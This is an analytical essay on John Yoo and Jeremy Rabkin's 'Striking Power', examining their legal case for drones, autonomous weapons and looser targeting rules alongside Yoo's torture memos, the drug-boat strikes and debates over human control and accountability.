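# John Yoo's legal defense of robotic and autonomous weapons in "Striking Power"

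## John Yoo's path from the Justice Department to robotic weapons

In *Striking Power* (2017), the American law professors Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo argue that robots, cyber weapons and space weapons can make war less destructive, and that the law of war should change so that states can make full use of them. They reason that a weapon that reliably hits its target can carry a smaller warhead and kills fewer bystanders, so a state can use force in small amounts. They say this allows coercion, by which they mean limited force that pushes an opponent to concede without destroying its army. They conclude that governments should refuse to ban such weapons and should drop some of the targeting rules that states wrote in the 1970s.

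Both authors came to the subject through law and politics. Yoo teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. According to his biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association, he clerked for Justice Clarence Thomas, served as general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and handled national security questions at the Justice Department after the September 11 attacks. His other books include *Point of Attack*, on preventive war. Rabkin taught government at Cornell for more than two decades before joining George Mason University's law school in 2007, and he wrote *Law Without Nations?* (2005), a defense of national sovereignty.

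### The legal terms

Lawyers divide the law on war into two bodies, and Yoo's case for drones depends on keeping them separate. *Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may use force. *Jus in bello*, also called the law of war or humanitarian law, covers how it may use force once fighting begins. Rabkin and Yoo give the example of the German army in the Second World War. Germany violated *jus ad bellum* by waging a war of aggression. A German soldier did not become a war criminal just by serving in that war, but he did if he deliberately killed civilians.

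Two rules of *jus in bello* matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An attacker may target an ammunition depot, but not the apartment block next to it. Proportionality limits the harm that an attack on the depot may do to the people in that block. The attack can be lawful even if some of them die, but the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Destroying a few crates of rifles would not justify bringing the building down.

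Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, codified both rules. For example, it forbids attacking a factory that serves only civilians, even if losing the factory would bring the enemy to the negotiating table. The United States has not ratified it, and in an interview with Weingarten (2017), *John Yoo on Killer Robots, Space Weapons, and The Future of Warfare*, Yoo praised President Reagan's refusal to do so. A state that has not joined a treaty may still have to obey a rule in it if the rule is also customary international law, which binds states because they follow it and accept it as law. Rabkin and Yoo deny that the protocol's targeting rules as a whole have that status.

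A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose human operator decides when to fire. In the first reported drone strike, in Yemen in 2002, an operator at a base in Djibouti launched the missile that killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, who had planned the bombing of the American destroyer *Cole*. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Rabkin and Yoo count the Navy's Phalanx gun, whose computers direct its fire at incoming missiles, as an early example.

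### At the Office of Legal Counsel

From 2001 to 2003 Yoo worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that tells the executive branch what the law allows. Two weeks after September 11 he signed the office's opinion *The President’s Constitutional Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorists* (2001). He concluded that the president could attack terrorist groups, even those with no demonstrable link to September 11, and that no statute could limit the amount of force, its method or its timing. In the last footnote he described the president's decisions on these matters as "unreviewable."

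Yoo next addressed the Geneva Conventions. In a draft of January 9, 2002, quoted in Today in Civil Liberties History's *John Yoo*, he wrote that the customary law of armed conflict "in no way binds the President" in detaining or trying members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Two days later Taft (2002), the State Department's legal adviser, objected that several conclusions the draft had presented as close questions were "actually incorrect as well as incomplete," and warned Yoo against breaking a fifty-year record of American compliance with the conventions. The objection did not change the outcome much. In the Justice Department's *Application of Treaties and Laws to al Qaeda and Taliban Detainees* (2002), issued on January 22, the office concluded that the conventions did not cover al-Qaeda detainees and that the president could suspend treaty obligations toward Afghanistan because it was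 a failed state.

Yoo became famous for his legal opinions on interrogation. In April 2002 the CIA asked what it could do under the federal torture statute to a captive, Abu Zubaydah, whom it described as one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members. Yoo and his superior, Jay Bybee, produced two memoranda dated August 1, 2002. One interpreted the statute in general, and the other reviewed ten specific techniques. Yoo signed a third memorandum, for the Pentagon, in March 2003.

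Yoo and Bybee's reasoning on waterboarding illustrates their method. The torture statute forbids acts specifically intended to cause severe physical or mental pain or suffering. It defines the mental kind as prolonged mental harm resulting from one of a few listed acts, including a threat of imminent death. Yoo and Bybee accepted that waterboarding was such a threat, but approved it because they concluded that no prolonged harm would follow. They relied on the CIA's psychological assessment of Zubaydah and on the experience of American trainees who had undergone the technique at a military survival school. In the general memorandum, they also used statutes on medical benefits to interpret "severe pain".

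The Justice Department's ethics office investigated for almost five years. It concluded that Yoo had committed "intentional professional misconduct" and that Bybee had acted with reckless disregard of his duties, according to JURIST's *DOJ clears Bush administration lawyers of professional misconduct allegations* (2010). David Margolis, the senior official who reviewed such findings, overruled the office in his *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010). He reasoned that under the department's framework, a lawyer commits misconduct only by breaching a known and unambiguous obligation, and that the office had not identified one. He instead found "poor judgment" and declined to refer either man to the state bar authorities.

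Margolis did not exonerate Yoo. He found flaws in the general memorandum's treatment of severe pain, self-defense and the president's powers as commander in chief. He thought other parts were debatable but slanted toward a narrow reading of the torture statute "at every turn." He considered it "a close question" whether Yoo had knowingly or recklessly misled his client, and he feared that Yoo's "loyalty to his own ideology and convictions" had kept him from seeing clearly what he owed that client.

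Yoo's defense at the time was partly procedural. He told the ethics office that it had reached its draft finding in "direct and outrageous violation" of its own rules, which required proof of a guilty state of mind. He also defended his reading of the medical statutes on the ground that courts do compare wording across unrelated laws. In its final report, the ethics office conceded that this technique was recognized but still thought these particular statutes useless for the purpose. The testimony Margolis collected supports Yoo's sincerity. Adam Ciongoli, a lawyer who had dealt with him, told investigators that Yoo would have refused to write opinions that conflicted with his view of presidential power. Jack Goldsmith, who later withdrew the opinions and criticized them harshly, did not believe that Yoo thought he was breaking the law. In October 2025, an interviewer asked Yoo whether he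 had second thoughts about the standards he had helped set after September 11, and he answered "I don't," according to the transcript in SDPB (2025).

Criticism of Yoo's government work does not necessarily apply to his book on robotic weapons. A critic in The New York Review of Books wrote that Yoo's government advice consistently held that the president can do whatever the president wants, but that complaint concerns the memoranda. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, announced a 2017 interview about both the book and the "torture memos", but the announcement draws no inference from one to the other. The lawyer Vincent Vitkowsky, in *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?* (2017), criticizes the book at length for its optimism about the new weapons and never mentions Yoo's time in government.

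On presidential power, the Geneva Conventions and interrogation, Yoo resolved doubtful legal questions in favor of executive freedom, and in the interrogation work he left out or underplayed the contrary arguments. This record is evidence of how he reads legal limits on force, so a reader of *Striking Power* has reason to check what the book leaves out. But it cannot prove that a particular argument about drones or autonomous weapons is wrong, and Rabkin, a career academic, is a co-author of all those arguments. The book is also more open than the memoranda, which officials acted on in secret as statements of existing law. Rabkin and Yoo name and quote their opponents and openly propose changing the law. Vitkowsky credits them with not presenting a radical revision of the law on targeting as a mere interpretation.

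### Targeted killing by drone

Yoo's defense of killing individual terrorists with remotely piloted drones links the two halves of his career. Rabkin and Yoo set it out in chapter 5, before they turn to autonomous weapons. They argue from three premises. First, an organization can wage war as well as a state can, and the September 11 attacks began a war between al-Qaeda and the United States. Second, a state at war may attack members of the enemy's forces without waiting until they are about to strike. Third, the attacker's distance from the target makes no difference under the law of war, so if a Navy SEAL may shoot a terrorist leader with a rifle, a drone operator may kill the same man from high altitude.

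Nearly all of the argument depends on its opening premise. The authors admit that if governments had to treat terrorism as crime, the drone strikes would violate most Western domestic law. American police may use deadly force only against someone who poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. The strikes were killing people who did not meet that standard, such as those who trained recruits, handled a group's supplies, or were still planning an attack.

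Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, and Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, reject the premise. By Rabkin and Yoo's account, Alston argued in 2010 that killing terrorist leaders away from any recognized battlefield amounts to killing civilians in peacetime. He also objected that drones "make it easier to kill without risk to a State's forces." O'Connell argues that terrorist attacks have the hallmarks of crime because they are sporadic, kill relatively few people and usually lack a state's support. She says they will almost never count as the "armed attack" that gives a state the right of self-defense under the United Nations Charter. In her view, a government should arrest terrorists and try them, and it commits an extrajudicial killing if it sends a drone instead.

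Rabkin and Yoo reply that these critics confuse *jus ad bellum* with *jus in bello*, because the choice between a drone, a missile and a commando team has no bearing on whether the United States may fight al-Qaeda at all. This is a good answer to Alston's complaint about risk-free killing, but not to O'Connell, who would object just as much to the commando team. Rabkin and Yoo partly concede this when they write that such arguments are not really about drones and "attack the very concept of a war against terrorist groups." They defend that concept on practical grounds, arguing that police standards fail against terrorism because by the time an attack is imminent it is too late to stop it. They may be right, but this is a reason why the law should permit the strikes, and O'Connell could accept it while still denying that the law does permit them.

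Harold Koh, who had attacked the Bush administration's terrorism policies as dean of Yale Law School, later gave important support to the legal premise of "Striking Power." As the Obama administration's top lawyer at the State Department, he declared in 2010 that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and that targeting rules do not depend on the type of weapon. Administrations of both parties therefore accepted the premise, though their agreement does not settle the matter for international lawyers outside the government.

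The authors suggest that precision strikes on terrorists "might not even rise to the level of 'war,'" which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If the strikes are not war, the permission to kill enemies on sight, which comes only with war, no longer applies, and the police standard that the authors want to avoid returns. The comparison with the SEAL also has a limit that matters later in the book. The SEAL and the drone operator both decide whom to kill, so their equivalence is weak evidence about a weapon that makes the selection itself.

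*Striking Power* also makes the humanitarian claim that drones spare civilians. It reports that the United States launched 389 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015, with a peak of 117 in 2010. It puts the death toll there for 2006 to 2015 at 158 civilians and 2,789 militants from al-Qaeda, the Taliban and allied groups, or about one civilian in every nineteen deaths. These figures come from the *Long War Journal*, a publication of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Later in the same chapter, the book cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the *New York Times* for estimates by outside groups that more than 3,000 suspected militants and over a thousand civilians were killed in the Middle East and East Africa, or roughly one civilian in every four deaths.

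Rabkin and Yoo do not comment on the gap. It may be partly because the second estimate covers a wider region and partly because of differences in who counts as a militant. According to the headline of the *New York Times* article they cite, the United States "Is Often Unsure About Who Will Die." Rabkin and Yoo consulted both databases in December 2016, so neither figure includes strikes from the decade since. The figures are cited to support the claim that drones spare civilians, but testing that claim would require knowing what crewed aircraft or ground raids would have done against the same targets. The book instead compares drones with the bombing of the Second World War and Vietnam.

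### Drug boats and the meaning of war

If an organization can be an enemy in war, the worry is that a president could treat any dangerous organization as one. The Trump administration provided a test on September 2, 2025, when American forces began destroying small boats that they accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and, later, the eastern Pacific. In *Killing Spree*, a report for the human rights group WOLA, Walsh (2026) counted 221 deaths in the videos that officials posted over nearly eleven months. The administration notified Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with unspecified drug cartels, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is Trump's war on drug cartels legal?* (2025). It was applying to cartels the legal structure that Yoo had helped build in 2001 for al-Qaeda.

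Yoo objected within weeks. In *What's Wrong with a Military Campaign Against the Drug Trade* (2025), he granted that drugs have killed far more Americans than most wars, with over 800,000 opioid deaths since 1999. But he argued that a country cannot go to war against every source of harm. He noted that the United States does not wage war on auto companies, though car crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year.

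A week later, in *The Wages of War and Punishment* (2025), Yoo wrote that the September 11 attacks qualified as war because they were organized violence against the American people for political purposes, on a scale normally within the reach only of states. Cartels lack a political purpose. They murder to protect a business, so he considers them criminals however many people they kill. He allows one exception, for a cartel that operates as the arm of a hostile government. The administration had claimed this about Venezuela, and Yoo thought the claim would change the legal position if it were true, but he wrote that the White House had yet to offer compelling evidence in court or to Congress.

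The article shows that Yoo does not defend every use of presidential power. Ilya Somin cites him for that reason in a post at The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) criticizing the boat strikes, calling him the leading champion of sweeping executive power over national security and noting that even he thinks Trump has gone too far. The article also shows how much Yoo's theory depends on motive. *Drug Boats, Drone Strikes and the Dangers of Avoiding Mirrors* (Opinio Juris, 2025) recounts that Jeh Johnson, Obama's homeland security secretary, distinguishes the boat strikes from the drone campaign partly on another ground, that police routinely catch and prosecute traffickers, while al-Qaeda's members hid beyond the reach of law enforcement. Yoo's three conditions do not include whether an arrest is possible, so a politically motivated group that commits violence on a large enough scale is a military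 enemy under his test even where police could arrest its members.

His demand for evidence is harder to reconcile with his earlier advice. In the Justice Department opinion of September 2001, he wrote that a president could use force against a group without proving its involvement in attacks to the standard of a criminal court or making the evidence public. For groups linked to the 2001 attack on American soil, one could explain the difference by saying that the attack and a vote of Congress had already established that there was a war. But Yoo also extended the opinion to terrorist groups with no demonstrable link to the attack. The vote did not cover those groups, and he left the judgment about them to the president alone.

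## Whether a weapon that selects its own targets can be lawful

An autonomous weapon takes the decision about whom to kill away from its operator, and Rabkin and Yoo defend such weapons separately in the second half of chapter 5. They mostly answer critics one at a time, but their replies add up to an argument with five premises:

1. The legality of a weapon turns on how its user employs it, not on how far away he is.
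2. States already have weapons that fire without a human decision for each shot, such as land mines, the Phalanx gun, and the Patriot and Iron Dome missile defenses.
3. Machines do not tire or panic, so they may make fewer mistakes than soldiers.
4. No accepted moral principle requires a human being to pull every trigger.
5. People remain responsible for what the weapon does, because someone has to order its deployment.

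*Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* (2017), an essay adapted from the book, concludes that states should keep developing these weapons and weigh the gains in accuracy "against any risk that robots will run amok." The main opponents of this view are Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, which in 2012 demanded a ban on the weapons and on research into them.

### Weapons that already fire by themselves

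Distance matters less here than it did for drones, since a soldier can switch on an autonomous weapon and stand beside it. But nobody applies the rules of distinction and proportionality to the particular target when the weapon fires. The general rule about use still helps Rabkin and Yoo. Unless a treaty bans a weapon, the law of war forbids it in itself only if no one can aim it at a military target or if it is bound to cause needless suffering. Lawyers judge any other weapon by its particular use, so one clearly lawful use is enough to show that the weapon is not illegal in itself.

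The Phalanx gun provides such a use when it defends a warship, usually with no civilians nearby and little time for a sailor to approve each burst. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) adds Aegis, the Navy's air-defense system. Aegis and Patriot also meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon when they run in "auto-fire" mode. If these weapons are lawful, autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful.

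Land mines are a much worse example for Rabkin and Yoo. A mine explodes when anyone steps on it, and most states have joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines. Rabkin and Yoo mention that the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, and they expect newer mines with limited lifespans and remote monitoring to do less harm to civilians. But the states that joined banned the whole class because mines kept killing civilians long after wars had ended. They could do so without believing that every minefield was unlawful, since one on the border between the two Koreas, which Rabkin and Yoo defend as a deterrent, might kill only soldiers. A government can therefore accept that autonomous weapons have lawful uses and still have a good reason to ban them if it doubts that armies will keep to those uses.

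Existing weapons are also a poor guide to how more ambitious ones would behave. Perez (2019), reviewing *Striking Power* in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, calls confidence in the machines' reliability possibly the book's weakest premise. He complains that the book treats "theoretical possibilities as morally certain outcomes." Perez draws on Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre distinguishes among devices that react to a single threshold, as a thermostat does, programs that apply rules to several variables, and machines that pursue a goal and choose their own steps. On that scale, a mine is close to a thermostat and Phalanx applies rules. A robot tank that fights its way through a town would have to pursue a goal, and the record of the simpler devices is weak evidence that it would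 do so lawfully.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers all of these machines, so a defender can use the ship's gun as the example while a critic uses the robot tank. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what the term means.

### Self-driving cars and the errors of soldiers

Rabkin and Yoo cite civilian traffic to support the claim that machines may err less than people. They write that Google's automated cars had gone more than half a million miles without an accident. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, with 32,000 deaths.

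These figures do not show that Google's cars were less deadly than human drivers. Dividing 3 trillion miles by 32,000 deaths gives one death per 94 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.005 deaths in half a million miles, so they would also have a 99.5 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone. The chance that drivers with the human death rate cause no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*n*/94 million), which drops below 5 percent only after about 280 million miles. Google's cars would have needed to drive roughly that far without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were less deadly. *Striking Power* also compares accidents of every kind for Google's cars with only deaths for human drivers. A human accident rate would have made a fairer comparison, but the book does not give one.

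Even a sound figure for self-driving cars would not transfer easily to war. An enemy, unlike other drivers, will try to fool the software by hiding weapons in civilian vehicles and looking for whatever it misreads.

Armies have since begun to buy such weapons. In July 2026 the Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Scholars still disagree about whether autonomous weapons are more accurate than soldiers, and even whether the comparison makes sense.

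In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller would allow an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if it can comply with the law of war there at least as well as human soldiers. The state that wants to use the weapon would have to prove this. He thinks machines may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but may take decades to meet it in dense cities, if they ever do.

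Marta Bo, one of the critics Heller answers, calls the superior accuracy of these weapons "a dubious proposition" and cites the record of AI-assisted targeting in current wars. She argues that a weapon's accuracy on test data may not predict its behavior in a new battle. She also doubts that anyone can compare machines with soldiers, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller replies that armies cannot fully test soldiers either, because no exercise reproduces the fear of death, and he points to figures on misidentification in Afghanistan and Iraq. But he concedes that machines "may not be better at those tasks now." Both sides rely mainly on psychology, the quality of training data and forecasts, and make little use of measured error rates for autonomous weapons. The exchange therefore does not refute the premise that machines *may* err less, but Rabkin and Yoo's conclusion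 calls for weighing accuracy against malfunction, and a government needs measured error rates to do that.

Rabkin and Yoo may also be comparing autonomous weapons with the wrong alternative. The Cornell law professor Michael Dorf, in Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), points out that remotely piloted weapons already keep the attacker's troops out of danger. Rabkin and Yoo themselves praise drone pilots for suffering less from fatigue and "the heat of combat." If so, much of the benefit they expect from taking soldiers off the battlefield is available with a human still making the decision. Autonomy adds speed and the ability to keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio link. Both are military advantages, but neither by itself makes an attack more careful, and Dorf notes that speed also leaves the computer to make grave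 mistakes.

### Meaningful human control

Critics of these weapons demand meaningful human control, meaning that a person keeps real judgment over each use of lethal force. Some think machines will judge badly. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants. Others would object even to an accurate machine. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology whom Rabkin and Yoo quote, considers it immoral in itself to design a system in which no accountable agent makes the decision to kill. Canadian AI researchers quoted by Hot Air (2017) placed weapons without meaningful human control on "the wrong side of a clear moral line."

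Rabkin and Yoo reply to Asaro that the leading works on the morality of war, including John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* and Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, do not advocate a rule that humans must pull every trigger. This shows little, since neither philosopher was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. Their better argument is that people have a greater interest in not being killed by mistake than in having a human make the decision. A villager choosing between a careful machine and a frightened nineteen-year-old might well prefer the machine. Heller likewise argues that anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on principle must reject them even where they would kill fewer civilians. That position is hard to defend if the machines really would kill fewer civilians, but until someone shows that they would, Asaro's principle does not force anyone to accept extra deaths.

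The practical objection depends on how much judgment the law requires. Heller thinks it usually requires less than critics suppose, because the law of war mostly classifies people and objects by what an observer can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and he surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag. A machine could in principle learn to recognize such signs. Heller still thinks human judgment is necessary in some cases, such as when two boys are playing with toy guns.

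His reasoning works better for distinction than for proportionality, which requires weighing civilian lives against military gain. Rabkin and Yoo weaken their own case here, because elsewhere in the chapter they argue that proportionality has no objective measure and that, in the words of the Pentagon manual they quote, the judgment "may be subjective and imprecise." If experienced commanders cannot turn the rule into a formula, programmers will have difficulty doing so. A commander could instead make the judgment himself before he switches the weapon on, by confining it to a place and time in which he expects few civilians. That is plausible for a ship at sea but much less so for a machine that searches a city for days. Rabkin and Yoo would rather change the proportionality test, but the case for autonomous weapons then depends on a separate and more controversial proposal.

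Perez describes Scharre's work as offering a middle position in which people and machines fight together. Humans would operate the weapons, judge whether a target is worth the harm to bystanders, and step in when circumstances change. Designers would still have to decide whether a machine that loses contact with its operators may attack only targets that a person has already approved, also defend itself, or also attack new targets that it finds. Scharre opens his book *Army of None* (2018) with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disregarded protocol when a computer falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Petrov's decision is a reason to keep people in a position to doubt the machine, although we can't infer from one good decision how often people decide well.

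### Who answers for a wrongful death

If no person chose the target, it may be unclear whom to hold responsible when the weapon kills the wrong people. Rabkin and Yoo reply that commanders should answer for "the foreseeable decisions of their robots," and suggest that programmers and designers might be liable too.

The 2017 op-ed *‘Killer Robots’ Can Make War Less Awful* gives a different answer. It replied to an open letter in which Elon Musk and dozens of other technology executives urged the United Nations to act against lethal autonomous weapons before "this Pandora's box is opened." A reposted copy carries only Rabkin's name, though some of its sentences closely match the book he wrote with Yoo. Rabkin argues that courts already hold the makers, sellers and operators of cars and airplanes liable for malfunctions, and that the threat of lawsuits gives Musk's company, Tesla, a reason to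 improve its cars. He grants that an automatic missile defense might shoot down an airliner. But he says such tragedies follow "a time-honored script" of public outrage, investigation and reform, and he expects the same with autonomous weapons.

On July 3, 1988, during a clash with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but its captain made the decision to fire. A Navy inquiry found that the equipment had correctly shown the plane climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. The case therefore supports Rabkin and Yoo's view that frightened people misread information that machines report correctly.

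The USS Vincennes's downing of Iran Air Flight 655 gives much less support to the op-ed's view of accountability. There was outrage and an inquiry, but no one faced a court-martial. Relatives of some of the victims sued the government and the companies that built the ship's weapons system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of all their claims. American law lets people sue the government for negligence, with an exception for the military's combatant activities in time of war. The court reasoned that under this exception the military owes no duty of care to the people at whom it directs force in combat, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would impose the same duty indirectly. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.

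The comparison with Tesla therefore fails. Someone injured by a defective car can sue its maker, but under *Koohi* the family of a civilian killed by an American weapon in combat cannot, so the weapon's maker does not face the pressure that Rabkin describes. Human control did not produce accountability in 1988 either, which counts against critics who expect it to.

The book's reliance on commanders also runs into difficulty with weapons that learn. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for his subordinates' war crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Rabkin and Yoo think that his responsibility for a machine could be even closer, because a machine has less discretion than a soldier. That is true of a weapon that follows fixed rules, but a learning system acquires its behavior from examples, and its makers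 may be unable to say why it mistook a bus for a troop carrier or when it will do so again.

Such an error does not fit the doctrine well. Software has no intent, so it cannot commit a war crime for which the commander could share the blame. If no one could have foreseen the error, it is also hard to say the commander should have known of it. A court could instead try the commander for his own conduct in sending an unreliable weapon among civilians. This would work if tests had revealed the fault, but not if the weapon passed its tests and then failed in untested conditions. Rabkin and Yoo mention the worry that machine learning may produce unpredictable results, but do not return to it when they discuss responsibility. Their word "foreseeable" excludes the unpredictable failures that worry critics most.

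Heller replies that unpredictability makes no difference to a dead civilian, and that an army should prefer a few unpredictable errors to many predictable ones. This is a sound argument about reducing deaths, but it doesn't establish whom a victim's family can hold responsible. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that American and international law already require human responsibility for any use of force. A court or tribunal must still be able to enforce that requirement, and JURIST reports that the law on who is responsible has not caught up with the weapons.

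### The law as it stands

Dorf goes further than most critics of the weapons and argues that current law may prohibit their use. According to the abstract of his Verdict column, autonomous weapons would currently do so little to limit civilian casualties that using them would probably violate customary international law. This cannot be true of every weapon that meets the Pentagon's definition, since it would outlaw Phalanx, but it is plausible for a machine that hunts people among civilians. The argument also depends on how well the weapons perform today, and Dorf has no strong view about a future in which they attack civilians less often than humans do. He therefore disagrees with Rabkin and Yoo less about the legal test than about how close the machines are to meeting it.

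Dorf was writing about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company whose military contract barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on February 27, 2026, as Lawfare recounts. A federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August, according to news reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). In October, former officials asked the appeals court in Washington to reconsider a decision in the dispute, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

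The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful purpose." Dorf argues that Anthropic needed explicit exceptions, even for uses that were arguably illegal anyway, because the company was right not to trust the Pentagon to interpret the law correctly. The same doubt applies to Rabkin and Yoo's preference for judging each use of a weapon over banning the whole class, because that approach protects civilians only if officials read the law honestly. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that the AI companies' "red lines" set "a remarkably low bar" because they concentrate on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons.

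Like Rabkin and Yoo, the law professors Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia oppose a ban. They have argued that a ban would carry its own "less visible" risk, that armies would fail to develop automation that spares civilians. *Killer Robots and the Laws of War in Monday's Wall Street Journal* (2013), which introduces their own op-ed, pairs the claim that autonomous weapons can save lives with a call to make sure that armies use them "ethically and legally." Anderson and Waxman want the weapons to satisfy the existing rules on targeting, while Rabkin and Yoo also want to loosen those rules. A reader can accept that some autonomous weapons are lawful on Anderson and Waxman's terms without accepting any of the changes *Striking Power* proposes.

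Yoo returned to the subject in April 2024 with "A Legal Framework for the Use of Drones in War," an essay in the Hoover Institution's *Drones* (2024), by Cropsey, Moyar and colleagues. By then the war in Ukraine had settled into trenches and artillery, and he called the benefits of the new weapons "evolutionary—not revolutionary." *Striking Power* had already described robots as an evolution in war, though it announced a coming revolution in the same paragraph, so mostly the tone changed. Yoo still opposed early bans, partly because states could not easily verify limits on computer programs. He mentioned Musk's call to ban "killer robots" but did not separately discuss weapons that select their own targets, and he described artificial intelligence as something that "helps human decision-makers." He did not withdraw the earlier book's claim that machines might make fewer errors than soldiers,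 or offer new evidence for it.

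## Attacks on civilian infrastructure and the case against new treaties

Rabkin and Yoo link autonomous weapons to attacks on civilian infrastructure. They argue that artillery and unguided bombs could hardly hit a civilian building without killing the people around it, and that precise weapons remove this reason for leaving such buildings alone. But neither requires the other. An army could adopt autonomous weapons without changing the law on what it may attack and use them only against military objectives, which is roughly what Anderson and Waxman want. It could also cut off a city's electricity with a crewed bomber.

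Rabkin and Yoo propose that states should prefer attacking civilian infrastructure to attacking a military facility when doing so takes less force and carries less risk of serious death and destruction. Vitkowsky calls this probably the most radical legal claim in the book, because the target need not have any military use. Existing law allows an army to bomb a bridge that carries tanks as well as commuters, but the proposed rule could also allow it to bomb a bridge that carries only commuters, to make their government give in. Rabkin and Yoo also mention power plants, airport radar, railway tracks and "financially sensitive locations."

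Rabkin and Yoo keep the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. J. M. Spaight, a legal analyst at Britain's air ministry, offered a similar bargain in 1924, when he wrote that he would "give you property to destroy if you will give me life to save." He thought bombers could hit factories at night, when they were empty. The bargain broke down in the Second World War. By Rabkin and Yoo's account, British studies in 1941 found that only 15 percent of bombs fell within five miles of their targets, and the Royal Air Force responded by attacking wider areas of German cities. Drones could make Spaight's bargain workable if inaccurate bombing was the only reason it failed.

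### The new test of proportionality

The existing rule compares the expected civilian harm with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Rabkin and Yoo object that this leaves no clear place for attacks that press enemy leaders to concede. They would ask instead whether the harms of an attack significantly outweigh its benefits in ending the conflict sooner and with less destruction. The harms would include the deaths of soldiers as well as civilians, and the benefits would include success in pressuring the enemy's leaders.

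Counting soldiers' deaths when judging an attack has some appeal. Someone who cares about conscripts' lives could reasonably find it odd that current law lets an army kill three hundred of them in their barracks but may forbid it to disable a civilian railway signal, even if nobody would be hurt.

But the new test is very permissive. An attack is unlawful only if its harm *significantly* outweighs its benefits, so one that does somewhat more harm than good would pass. The benefits also depend on a political forecast. Suppose a general expects a war to kill another 20,000 people and believes that destroying the power grid has a one in ten chance of ending it at once. He would expect to save 2,000 lives, and could accept several hundred civilian deaths as a side effect. If the true chance is one in a hundred, the expected number of lives saved is only 200, and the attack would probably kill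 more people than it saved.

Nobody can measure that chance in advance, and generals have reason to overestimate it. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape concluded from a study of past air campaigns that punishing civilians rarely makes a government concede. Rabkin and Yoo call it unworkable to ask commanders to assign a value to an enemy civilian's life and weigh it against military gains. But their own test still requires that comparison, along with a prediction about the enemy's politics.

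### Additional Protocol I and customary law

In chapter 4, Rabkin and Yoo attribute the current targeting rules to the politics of the 1970s. Developing and communist states held a majority at the Geneva conference that wrote Additional Protocol I, and the conference invited the Palestine Liberation Organization and the African National Congress. The majority wanted to restrain air power, which they associated with rich countries, and to protect guerrillas. Arab delegations proposed banning any attack that destroyed civilian objects, whatever the military gain. Western delegations won the more flexible proportionality rule and in return accepted stricter limits on attacking civilian objects.

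The resulting treaty bars attacks on anything that is not a military objective. An attacker who doubts whether a school or a house is serving the enemy must presume that it is not. He may not strike civilian objects in reprisal, and he keeps his duties toward civilians even when the enemy hides behind them. The same conference weakened a companion treaty on civil wars, which developing countries were more likely to fight. It cut the draft from 47 articles to 27 and dropped the general protection of civilian objects. This is good evidence that the majority had its own interests in mind.

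The majority at the Geneva conference took up an idea that was already half a century old. As Rabkin and Yoo themselves recount, a conference of Western legal experts drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923. Beyond the front lines, the draft limited bombing to military objectives, including arms factories and transport lines in military use. Governments never adopted the draft. Most Western states, including Germany, Britain and France, have since joined the protocol, some with reservations about reprisals.

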